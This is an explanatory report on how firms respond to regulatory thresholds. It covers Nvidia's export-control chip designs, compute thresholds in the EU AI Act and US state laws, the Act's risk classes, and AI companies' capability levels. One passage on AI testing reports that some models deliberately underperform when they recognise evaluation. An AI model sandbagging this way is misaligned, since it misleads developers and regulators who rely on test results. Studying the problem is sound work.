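### What carries over to AI

Mehta (2026) argues in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that fixed thresholds for AI will invite the same strategic behaviour as those in banking. Mehta argues by analogy and offers no data on AI companies. How far the analogy holds depends on how large the notch is, how well a company controls the quantity the rule measures, and how likely the company is to be caught.

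Banks' behavior depended on the size of the notch. Naylor and colleagues found less window-dressing among banks that already had to meet a national capital requirement higher than the international one. A lower international score would have saved these banks nothing. In AI, the size of the notch depends on what a company has already built. The first model to cross a threshold may require new security controls and monitoring, while the next can use the same systems at little extra cost. A company is therefore most tempted to stop short before its first crossing. Some costs recur, such as the computing power OpenAI uses for monitoring. Like the French duties, this cost grows with the size of the operation.

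How much control people have over the measured quantity affects how much they respond and how tightly they bunch. Banks with large repo businesses, which they can wind down quickly, reduced their scores by about 7 points more than other banks at year-end. Each bank's score also depends on what other banks do, so those that cut the most seemed to aim for a comfortable margin below the line. A French employer, by contrast, can count staff exactly and stop at 49.

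The computing power used to train a model is more like headcount, because a developer can plan it in advance. Capability is harder to target because nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until after training. A developer that wanted to stay below a capability threshold would need a wide margin, so any bunching would be spread out and hard to see. But the developer usually runs the tests too, so it may have more control over the result than over the capability itself. It also gives up much less by testing half-heartedly than by building a weaker model. Where companies test their own models, reporting responses, such as weak testing, are therefore a greater worry than real ones, such as limiting the model's capability.

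Whether a false report is worth the risk depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose a firm caught relabelling in the earlier example has to pay for the safeguards (50) and a fine of 250. Relabelling then costs an average of 5 + 300p, where p is the chance of being caught. A firm with an a of 150 would lose far too much by stopping at 100, so it relabels if p is below 15% and installs the safeguards otherwise. The firm at 108 can cut to 100 for 32, so it relabels only if p is below 9%. Better checks would lead the more dangerous firm, at 150, to install the safeguards, but the firm at 108 would make a real cut instead.

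Banks seem to make a similar calculation. Those just above a threshold cut less than those just below it. Naylor and colleagues suggest that banks just above the threshold may expect supervisors to use their judgement to move them back up if they fall below it.

Checking an AI company is harder than checking a bank. Supervisors can audit a bank's balance sheet, but Mehta points out that there is no equivalent for a model's capability. Mehta also notes that some models can deliberately do badly when they recognise that they are being tested. A low score could then mislead the developer as well as the regulator.

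AI capability also changes much faster than a firm's headcount. Suppose the capability a developer wants to build rises by 1 unit a month. Under the threshold in the model, the developer's product would stay at 100 for ten months and then jump to 110. The threshold would delay the more capable product but not prevent it, and the developer's next step would be bigger than any it would have taken without the rule. The delay is useful only if someone uses those months to prepare safeguards.

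The bunching estimator works poorly for AI thresholds. Pakistani tax records and French employment data contain enough cases to show a smooth curve and a clear break in it. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, and each releases a handful a year, so three models just under a line could easily be a coincidence. Researchers who want to know whether a company deliberately kept a model under the line will usually have to examine how it made that decision.

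## Have AI and chip companies kept products under legal thresholds?

Chip companies have openly kept products under legal thresholds more than once. Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports of powerful AI chips to China, and Nvidia, the largest maker of such chips, has repeatedly designed products that fall just outside the restrictions. Companies that train AI models also face legal thresholds, but nobody has yet shown that any of them deliberately kept a model below one.

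### The 2022 limits and the A800

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes export rules, set the first limits in October 2022. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more and scored at least 4,800 for processing performance. The score is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 4,800.

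Nvidia's A100 chip exchanged data at 600 GB/s and scored 4,992, so it only just met both conditions. The newer H100 reached 900 GB/s and scored about 15,800. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers two substitutes, the A800 and the H800, which had the same scores but exchanged data at only 400 GB/s. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, this change barely affected performance in real AI work, and Nvidia shipped hundreds of thousands of the two chips to China.

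The rule's weakness was that it covered only chips that met both conditions. Nvidia could avoid it by reducing whichever feature its customers would miss least, so for the A800 it slowed the interconnect (the link between chips) and kept all the processing power. Nvidia gave up very little and kept its Chinese market, as the notch model predicts. The slower interconnect did little to prevent what officials were worried about. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on H800s.

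None of this broke the law. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chips as a way to comply with the law while still selling to China.

### The 2023 rewrite and the H20

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that chips below its limits could offer "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the interconnect condition, so a score of 4,800 was enough on its own to restrict a data-centre chip.

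Buyers could still buy more chips with lower scores. CSET thinks officials wanted to lower the limit to 1,600 without covering old data-centre chips and ordinary gaming chips. So they added performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Newer chips do more work in the same area, so density roughly indicates how advanced a chip is.

Data-centre chips now fell into three tiers for export to China:

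- A chip needed a full licence if it scored 4,800 or more, or if it scored at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.
- Below that, the exporter had to notify the agency in advance if the chip scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.
- Anything lower was free of these controls.

Gaming chips needed only the advance notice, and only if they scored 4,800 or higher. This exemption depends partly on how a company markets a chip, which gives companies a reason to relabel chips, but the score limits how powerful a relabelled chip can be.

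Nvidia then designed a new set of chips for China. Its published specifications put each of them just under one of the new lines.

| Chip | Limit it stays under | Chip's own figure | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H20 | Score of 2,400 | 2,368 | 1.3% |
| L20 | Density of 3.2 | 3.14 | 2% |
| L2 | Score of 1,600 | 1,544 | 3.5% |
| RTX 4090 D (gaming) | Score of 4,800 | About 4,710 | 2% |

This bunching is visible without statistical analysis. A chip designer can control these figures almost as precisely as a French employer can count staff.

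The H20 also shows that a firm can meet a density limit by wasting silicon. Nvidia used the same 814-square-millimetre piece of silicon as in the H100 and disabled much of its processing, which gave a density of 2.9. A 400-square-millimetre chip with the same score would have had a density of 5.92, which would have put it in a stricter tier that required a full licence.

Dropping the old limit on interconnect speed had another drawback, because Nvidia then raised the speed back to 900 GB/s. It also gave the H20 faster memory than the H100 has. Memory speed matters a great deal when a model is answering questions, because the chip has to keep reading the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) from memory. The score was a reasonable proxy for how useful a chip was in training, but a poor one for running a finished model.

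In April 2025, the government restricted the H20 as well. It told Nvidia that the company would need a licence to export to China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, according to a company statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs*. This restored interconnect speed as a criterion, 18 months after officials had removed it.

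Another concern was that a limit on each chip doesn't limit how much computing power a customer can assemble. The 2022 rule had separately restricted chips for Chinese supercomputers above a certain size. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* quotes the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which argued that Tencent had installed H20s in a facility for training a large model, "very likely in breach" of that restriction. The think tank is an advocate, and its assessment is not a legal finding.

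Restricting a named product and its equivalents leaves companies less room to redesign their chips than a published formula does, but it also makes planning harder. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge and its shares fell almost 7% in after-hours trading. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, had read the 2023 rewrite as a warning to chipmakers not to bother designing for China because "the rules will catch up". The rules did briefly catch up with the H20, but in July Nvidia's chief executive announced that the company had approval to sell it in China again (AP News, *Nvidia's CEO says it has approval to sell its H20*, 2025).

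### Chip rules in late 2026

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security made it easier to get a licence to export much stronger chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The rule names Nvidia's H200, which scores about 15,800, and AMD's MI325X. This is a form of tier deflation, though officials did it openly and attached conditions.

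The MI325X scores about 20,900, less than 1% below the new limit. AMD was already selling the chip before the rule existed, so officials seem to have set the limit to fit it, even though on a graph it would look just like the H20.

The rule also makes it harder to design chips to get just under its limits. A chip has to be below both limits to qualify, so cutting one feature isn't enough. It must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, which removes the reward for designing a new chip to fit. Exporters must now have an independent American laboratory test samples, whereas the 2022 rule used performance figures from the manufacturer's manual or brochure. Shipments of a product to China also can't exceed half of its shipments to American customers.

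None of these measures stopped Chinese companies from renting chips in other countries. CSET had pointed out this gap in its analysis of the 2023 rule, and officials addressed it in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a certain amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a combined score of 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H200s.

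This measure is much closer to what officials care about, since operators can no longer stay under the threshold by using many weak chips. Data centres that share work over a network count together, so dividing the chips between buildings isn't enough to avoid it either. But operators can still adjust how they organise their computing power. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, already advises those with several sites to consider whether the rule would count them together, and whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

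### Thresholds for models and their developers

Laws on AI models mostly set thresholds by training compute, the total number of mathematical operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning risk of widespread harm across the EU, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission and take on extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents.

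A developer whose model exceeds the 10²⁵ threshold can argue that the model's specific characteristics mean it shouldn't be in the systemic-risk class, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) criticises the class for being binary. Carey argues that the category stands in for uncertainty about what these models might do, and that it leaves developers to make many of the decisions about what the risk is. The right to object does help with bunching, because a developer with a harmless model just above the threshold can contest the classification instead of training a weaker model.

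Under a separate Commission rule of thumb, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. The threshold is therefore higher for models that took more computing power to train. A company that uses 6 × 10²⁴ operations for further training stays below the threshold if the original took 3 × 10²⁵, because a third of that is 10²⁵. It crosses the threshold if the original took 1.2 × 10²⁵, because a third of that is 4 × 10²⁴. This gives companies that want to avoid the duties a reason to start from the model that took more computing power to train, which may well be the more capable one.

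American states set the compute threshold for models ten times higher and add a test of company size. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

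New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and also has a $500 million revenue test. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 instead covered developers that spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law for large frontier developers, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028.

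Revenue is easier to audit than training compute, and counting affiliates makes it harder for a company to get under the threshold by splitting in two. Few companies would turn away customers to avoid publishing a safety framework. But revenue measures how well a company can afford to comply, and has little to do with how dangerous its models are. A start-up with billions from investors and few customers could train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and still avoid the heaviest duties. New York's earlier spending test would have covered such a company.

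### Why training compute is a weak measure

Training compute suits legislators because developers can plan it in advance, but it has several weaknesses as a measure of capability.

One is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. Suppose the large model, the teacher, has 200 billion parameters and was trained on 25 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the teacher's training took about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The teacher then generates 10 trillion tokens, at about two operations per parameter per token, and the developer trains a student model with 30 billion parameters on them.

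| What counts towards the student's total | Operations | Above 10²⁵? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training the student | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | No |
| The above, plus writing the training text | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | No |
| The above, plus training the teacher | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

The student model is the same in every row, but the total varies by a factor of 20. Counting the teacher's training in full isn't obviously right either, because a developer could use one teacher for a hundred students, some of them very weak. New York's 2025 bill dealt with this by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the computing power for them cost more than $5 million.

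Developers can also make a model more capable after training by giving it more computation for each answer. A model that writes out 100,000 tokens of reasoning can solve problems that it would get wrong with 1,000, and a developer can have it make many attempts and choose the best. None of this adds to the training compute, so two products built on the same model can have the same training compute but quite different capabilities.

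A fixed computation threshold weakens as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every year, a model that takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations today will take 10²⁵ in two years. A US export rule from January 2025 would have adjusted for this. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains that the rule restricted exports of the weights (the learned parameters) of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, but exempted models that anyone could download and closed models less powerful than the best downloadable model. The threshold would have risen as downloadable models improved. The government announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and the November 2026 chip rule formally removed most of it, including the category for model weights.

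Even the basic calculation of training compute is open to dispute. Developers can estimate it from the number of chips, the training time and the share of each chip's maximum speed that they used. If 10,000 H100s run for 30 days at 40% of their maximum speed, the total is just over 10²⁵ operations. At 35%, it is 9 × 10²⁴, so a small change in one assumption can move the same training run across the threshold. Chip exporters had a similar difficulty with the 2022 score, and in 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote its instructions because companies had found several ways to calculate it.

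### Is there a pile of models below the line?

Nobody has published convincing evidence that AI models bunch just under 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ training operations. The best public data come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the training compute of notable models. By June 2025, it had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵, so the EU's threshold hadn't stopped leading developers from crossing it, though a few others may have deliberately stayed below it.

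The data are too thin to reveal a modest cluster of models just below the 10²⁵ threshold. Suppose the training compute of 30 models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶. On average, 1.5 of them would fall between 8 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵, and there would be about a 6% chance of finding four or more there. The estimates are also uncertain, because many developers don't publish their training compute. If an estimate could be off by a factor of two, a model listed at 9 × 10²⁴ could be anywhere from 4.5 × 10²⁴ to 1.8 × 10²⁵. Errors of that size would spread a real cluster across both sides of the threshold.

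A model below the threshold isn't proof of avoidance either. Based on its published design, DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a third of the EU threshold. Export controls limited DeepSeek's access to chips, and the company chose a design that uses only a small part of the model for each token. Those reasons are enough to explain the figure without European law. Other developers run out of money for more training, or want a model small enough to run cheaply.

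The evidence about Nvidia is convincing, and it doesn't depend on counting. Nvidia made a special version of its chip for the restricted market, changing the features that the rule measured, and sold a stronger chip everywhere else. When the rule changed, Nvidia changed the design again. Comparable evidence about an AI developer might be a training run that it cut short at 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a weaker model that it made only for Europe, or internal messages about the threshold.

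There are also good reasons to expect less avoidance from AI developers than from Nvidia. Nvidia stood to lose a large market and could stay in it by modifying an existing chip. A developer that crosses the 10²⁵ threshold can still sell its model in Europe if it meets the extra duties. Staying under the threshold would mean either offering a weaker model everywhere or training a separate one for Europe, which would usually hurt a company competing to have the best model more than complying would.

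This could change as the laws take effect. Two of the three state laws don't apply yet, and Pakistani taxpayers seemed to learn about notches over several years. Illinois's audits will make its threshold more expensive to cross from 2028. Smaller developers approaching a threshold for the first time will probably have the most reason to stay below it, and their training compute is often hard for outsiders to estimate.

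## How does a system end up in one class of the EU AI Act and not another?

The EU AI Act places a system in one of four risk classes based on a list of uses and on what its provider, the company that sells it under its own name, writes about its purpose. Unlike the legal limits on chips and training runs, these classes have no numerical thresholds. A provider may therefore only have to rewrite a brochure to change its system's class, whereas Nvidia had to redesign a chip to stay under a limit.

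The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on May 19, explain how the Commission reads the classification rules and give many worked examples. They are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026). In July, legislators amended the Act for the first time through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which is also relevant to classification.

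### The steps in order

A provider starts with Article 5, which bans a short list of practices. These include social scoring, building face-recognition databases by scraping pictures from the internet, and inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Omnibus added systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. This ban covers even an ordinary image generator if it can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lacks adequate safeguards. The provider can therefore take the generator out of the prohibited class by adding adequate safeguards.

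If Article 5 doesn't apply, the provider turns to Article 6, which sets out two ways a system can be high-risk. The first concerns products such as toys, lifts and medical devices, which are covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to check the product before it goes on sale. Lift software that detects a jammed door would be a safety component, but software that only shortens waiting times would not, unless its failure could hurt someone.

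The other route is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. To be high-risk by this route, a system must have one of the listed uses, such as evaluating job applicants, and not just work in one of these areas. The list is exhaustive, though the Commission can amend it.

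A system with a listed use can still escape under Article 6(3) if it does one of four limited jobs:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves work that a person has already finished, for instance by polishing the wording of a manager's report.
- It detects where decisions depart from earlier patterns, and doesn't replace or influence the original judgement without proper human review.
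- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by finding the legal provisions that an official will need.

Meeting one of these conditions is enough for the exemption. The European Commission says that there is no separate test of whether the system is dangerous, and accepts that "certain risks might remain". The exemption therefore depends on the kind of task and its influence on the decision, and nobody has to estimate how likely or how large any harm would be.

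The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. For example, an AI tool that checks a company's past hiring decisions for inconsistencies can be exempt if it works on anonymous records, but it is high-risk if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

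Finally, the provider checks the transparency duties in Article 50. For example, people must be able to tell when they are dealing with an AI system, and providers must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video as such.

### Why the pyramid misleads

The transparency duties apply whether or not a system is high-risk, so a system can be in two of the four classes at once. Officials and consultants often draw the classes as a pyramid, with prohibited systems at the top and minimal-risk systems at the bottom, which wrongly suggests that each system has only one level. One of the European Commission's examples is a system that scores job applicants' answers, possibly while talking to them through an avatar. The scoring makes the system high-risk, and the conversation adds transparency duties. If the avatar only told applicants about the company's canteen, only the transparency duties would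 apply.

The pyramid also leaves out exempted systems. Their providers don't have to meet the high-risk duties, but unlike the provider of a spam filter, they must document why the exemption applies and register the system in an EU database.

### One shift planner, two classes

A tool that plans employees' shifts can fall into different classes of the Act, depending on the data it uses. One version ranks workers by punctuality, missed shifts, refused offers and customer ratings, and gives the highest-ranked workers the most important shifts. The other uses only workers' stated availability and any permits the job requires, such as a forklift licence.

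| Question | Planner with behaviour data | Planner with availability and permits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does Article 5 ban it? | No | No |
| Is it part of a product under Annex I? | No | No |
| Does Annex III list the use? | Yes, allocating tasks by individual behaviour | No, if it stays within agreed working terms |
| Can Article 6(3) exempt it? | No, it profiles workers and affects their pay | Not needed |
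| Does Article 50 apply? | Only if, for example, it chats with workers | Only if, for example, it chats with workers |
| Result | High-risk | Not high-risk |

The condition in the third row matters because Annex III also covers decisions that affect the terms of a working relationship, and the European Commission counts working-time arrangements among these terms. Significantly changing someone's regular hours is such a decision, but scheduling lunch within an assigned shift isn't. A planner whose only data about workers is their availability could therefore still be high-risk if it cut someone from five shifts a week to two. The Commission adds that supposedly neutral criteria can't be a proxy for nationality or ethnicity.

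A vendor that removes the ratings makes a real change. But if it replaces them with an empty "priority" field that each customer can fill however it likes, and advertises the product as an availability planner, the dispute would be about what the vendor intended.

### Where a provider has room to choose

A provider sets its system's intended purpose through its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, under the definition reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). DLA Piper explains that the Commission's draft would treat a provider as intending high-risk uses if it presents its system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the marketing promoted them. DLA Piper expects this requirement to be hard to meet for the makers of general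 assistants, many of whom advertise uses in recruitment or legal research.

The draft is more lenient towards narrow descriptions. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, foreseeable misuse doesn't in itself count as part of the intended purpose. An all-purpose assistant could therefore be classed as high-risk, while similar software sold strictly as a document organiser might not be, even if the seller could foresee that some customers would use it to rank applicants. A customer that uses a general tool for a high-risk purpose may take on the provider's duties, but may be less able to meet them because it didn't build the system.

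Providers might also divide a product into parts. A recruitment package could include tools that organise CVs, rank candidates and schedule interviews. The CV organiser or the scheduler could be exempt on its own. The European Commission would treat the package as a single high-risk system if the parts together materially influence decisions about individuals, and it extends this rule to AI agents that work together. Parts stay exempt only if they are "genuinely separable" and don't feed results into the decision. This closes the simplest way to avoid high-risk classification, though companies can still argue about what is separable, particularly when a customer connects tools from different suppliers.

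The Commission rejects the general defence that a tool only prepares a decision that a person makes, because adding a human reviewer doesn't change what the tool is for, and high-risk systems must have human oversight anyway. The reviewer's role matters only as evidence that the system's own task is procedural or preparatory. Supplying general background information can count as preparatory, but making a recommendation about a particular person can't, and even labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" probably doesn't count either.

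A small difference in what a system does can change its class. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool that writes a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications is exempt. If the tool chooses the qualifications itself, it is high-risk because it affects who can get the job. The Commission also classes a background-checking tool as high-risk even though a person formally reviews its results, partly because, in practice, those results heavily influence which candidates advance. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement that the intended purpose is the only relevant factor. A provider can describe its intentions before launch, but it may not know how closely busy recruiters will follow the tool's advice.

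Under Article 6(3), the provider also decides for itself whether an exemption applies, and it needs nobody's approval before selling the system. National authorities can ask for its written assessment, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. The EU's AI Office takes on this role for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. As with the relabelling firm in the notch model, the temptation to misclassify depends on how likely an authority is to check.

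The Omnibus made it somewhat harder for outsiders to help check exemption claims. It kept the public registration of exempted systems, which legislators called crucial for public accountability, but shortened the form. Providers must still give the system's purpose and the condition for exemption they rely on. They no longer have to summarise their reasons or list the countries where they sell the system. A journalist or a rejected applicant can see that a company claims its tool is "preparatory", but only the authorities can demand the reasoning behind that claim.

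### Evidence that providers use this room

There is no direct evidence yet that providers use any of these options to avoid the high-risk class. The duties for Annex III systems don't apply until December 2027, so there is no collection of claimed exemptions to examine and no record of penalties for false claims.

Legal advice is the closest thing to evidence. Wilson Sonsini tells providers to draft their promotional material, contracts and instructions carefully and avoid promoting high-risk uses unless they intend to sell a high-risk system. This shows that lawyers see the description as something to manage, but not that any company has described a product falsely. A company that follows the advice by actually giving up the recruitment market has done what the law intends.

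Only argument, not direct evidence, suggests that providers will split products or overstate the human's role. The Commission evidently expects both, since it wrote rules against them. Banks and chipmakers have behaved in ways that make the argument plausible, but they responded to numbers they could check precisely. A provider that relies on a generous reading of "preparatory" can't be sure that an authority will agree. Some cautious companies may therefore treat a harmless tool as high-risk, which would be tier inflation.

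### How many systems are high-risk?

When it proposed the law in 2021, the Commission estimated that 5 to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. Two later studies by German organisations produced higher figures.

appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) applied the drafts then under negotiation to 106 AI systems used in companies. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and couldn't decide on the other 40%. The true share in the sample could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 58%. Most of the unclear cases concerned critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety.

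The appliedAI Institute later studied German AI startups. Of the 559 it could classify, about 142 (25.4%) were high-risk. It couldn't classify another 69. The high-risk share of all 628 would be 23% if none of those 69 were high-risk and 34% if all of them were. Both figures assume the study classified the other 559 correctly.

The high-risk shares in the two studies are closer than they look, because the 2023 study's share would have been 30% if it had left out unclear cases, as the startup figure does. The studies differ more in the share of cases they left undecided, which was 40% in the 2023 study and 11% in the startup study. That gap doesn't show that the final law is clearer, because the studies used different methods and one counted systems while the other counted companies.

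Neither study refutes the Commission's range, because startups and companies that work with an AI institute aren't a random sample of the market. A sample with many medical or recruitment tools will contain more high-risk systems than one with many spam filters. None of the three figures is weighted by use, so a hiring tool that screens a million applicants counts the same as one with no customers. The 2023 study predates the final exemption, so it is now more useful as a measure of doubt about classification than as an estimate of the high-risk share. Providers have the most room to pick the cheaper class in good faith when they can't tell which one applies.

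### What the high-risk class costs

The Commission's 2021 impact assessment put the cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Checking compliance would add €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs equal 5 to 9% of the system's value. Customers would also spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

These figures leave out the quality management system that every high-risk provider needs, a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. The study behind the assessment, led by the Brussels think tank CEPS, estimated that a company without one would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. For a startup with one product, that could be more than the product is worth. A company that already makes medical devices probably has most of such a system in place.

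Critics of the law arrived at much larger totals. The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, forecast in 2021 that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. CEPS researchers replied that the forecast misused their 17% overhead figure, which applied only to high-risk systems at companies that weren't already doing any of the required work.

All of these estimates predate the final list of duties and the exemption, and they rest on assumptions about staff time, not on what companies actually spent. They also assumed that technical standards would be ready to guide companies, but the standards were late, and in 2026 the European Parliament and Council acknowledged that the burden was heavier than expected.

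A provider's first high-risk product is much more expensive than its next because the quality management system is a cost per company rather than per product. This split affects behaviour more than the total costs do. The Omnibus lowers the initial cost for small and medium-sized companies by letting all of them use a simplified version of the quality management system, which the Act had offered only to the smallest.

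It also extends several other concessions to a new group, "small mid-caps", which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. Legislators wanted to spare growing companies a sudden jump in duties. The change reduces the jump at the old size limit but creates another at the new one.

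### The Omnibus and the new dates

The European Commission proposed the changes in November 2025 in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). The final law took effect on July 27, 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), six days before the duties for Annex III systems were due to start. Legislators postponed those duties because standards and national authorities weren't ready.

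| Rules | Date they apply |
| --- | --- |
| Most transparency duties | August 2, 2026 |
| New bans on intimate images and child abuse material | December 2, 2026 |
| Marking of synthetic content by generators already on sale before August 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk duties, Annex III uses | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk duties, Annex I products | August 2, 2028 |

The prohibitions and transparency duties therefore apply in early December 2026, but the high-risk duties between them in the pyramid don't. An employer can use the behaviour-based shift planner without the Act's high-risk safeguards for another year, although employment and data-protection law still apply. The delay doesn't extend to chatbots or deepfakes, as COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* and AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* both stress.

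Whether the high-risk duties apply also depends on when a system reaches the market. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council apply this exemption to a whole model of system, so a provider that lawfully sells one unit before the date can keep selling the same design without the new duties. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2, 2030. A vendor that launches its shift planner in November 2027 could sell it to shops for years without complying, while a competitor that launches the same product a month later would have to comply at once.

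This gives providers a reason to launch early and then avoid major redesigns, even ones that would make a product safer or fairer. Most software changes often, so few vendors could freeze a design for long, but vendors would have a reason to describe each update as minor.

The Omnibus also changed how the Act treats AI in products. It narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI that only improves convenience or efficiency now stays out of the high-risk class unless its failure would endanger someone. It also took machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime and required the Commission to write matching requirements into machinery law by August 2028. The first change is a form of tier deflation, though the exception for dangerous failures should keep most risky systems in the high-risk class. Whether the second lowers protection depends on how closely the machinery rules match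 the ones they replace.

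## How do AI companies decide which capability level a model has reached?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google decide a model's capability level in much the same way. They test the model, ask experts to interpret the results, and leave the decision to their own executives or an internal body. They have to test because the levels depend on what the model can do, whereas under the AI Act a provider can often work out its system's class by describing the product.

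### The levels now in force

| Company | Levels | What they cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | High and Critical | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement |
| Anthropic | Four capability thresholds | Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, new kinds, AI systems in a position to commit sabotage, automated research |
| Google | Five Critical Capability Levels and two lower Tracked Capability Levels | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, evading oversight |

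OpenAI's levels date from April 2025, and in May 2026 OpenAI still called the framework behind them the foundation of its approach. Anthropic's thresholds come from the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July. None of them covers cyberattacks, so Astra's Critical rating would have no equivalent there. A system reaches the sabotage threshold only if people rely on it heavily and give it access to sensitive assets, so a model could cross this threshold after its release without changing.

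Anthropic's AI Safety Levels now exist mainly in name. The company promises to maintain or improve its "ASL-3 protections", which include classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find weaknesses, and security controls. For more dangerous models, Anthropic describes what a developer should be able to argue convincingly, because it can't yet specify which tests or safeguards those models will need.

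All three companies have a threshold for models that help people without special expertise or resources to make biological weapons, but they word it differently:

- OpenAI rates a model High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, meaning help beyond what they could get from the tools of 2021.
- Anthropic asks whether a model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage.
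- Google sets its Critical level where a model "provides low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios" and so adds to the expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

None of the three companies gives a figure for how much help is "meaningful" or "significant". OpenAI and Anthropic define the user by training, while Google defines the user by resources. A model that helped only a poorly funded team of trained biologists could therefore reach Google's level without reaching OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

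### From test results to a decision

OpenAI runs automated tests and checks whether their scores can be trusted through slower work, such as expert attacks on the model or studies in real laboratories. Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score that the company chooses in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a level. The Safety Advisory Group receives a report on the results and can conclude that the model has or hasn't reached the level, or ask for more research. The framework calls for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so a single score isn't enough to decide. The group uses a second report to judge whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough.

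Google runs what it calls early warning evaluations, which are meant to alert it before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level. It acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Approval for release comes from "the appropriate governance function", which Google's framework doesn't identify.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and what to do about the risks. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the directors. The board and the trust must approve the decision only if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other companies' models. At all three companies, the people who decide a model's level work for the company that wants to sell it.

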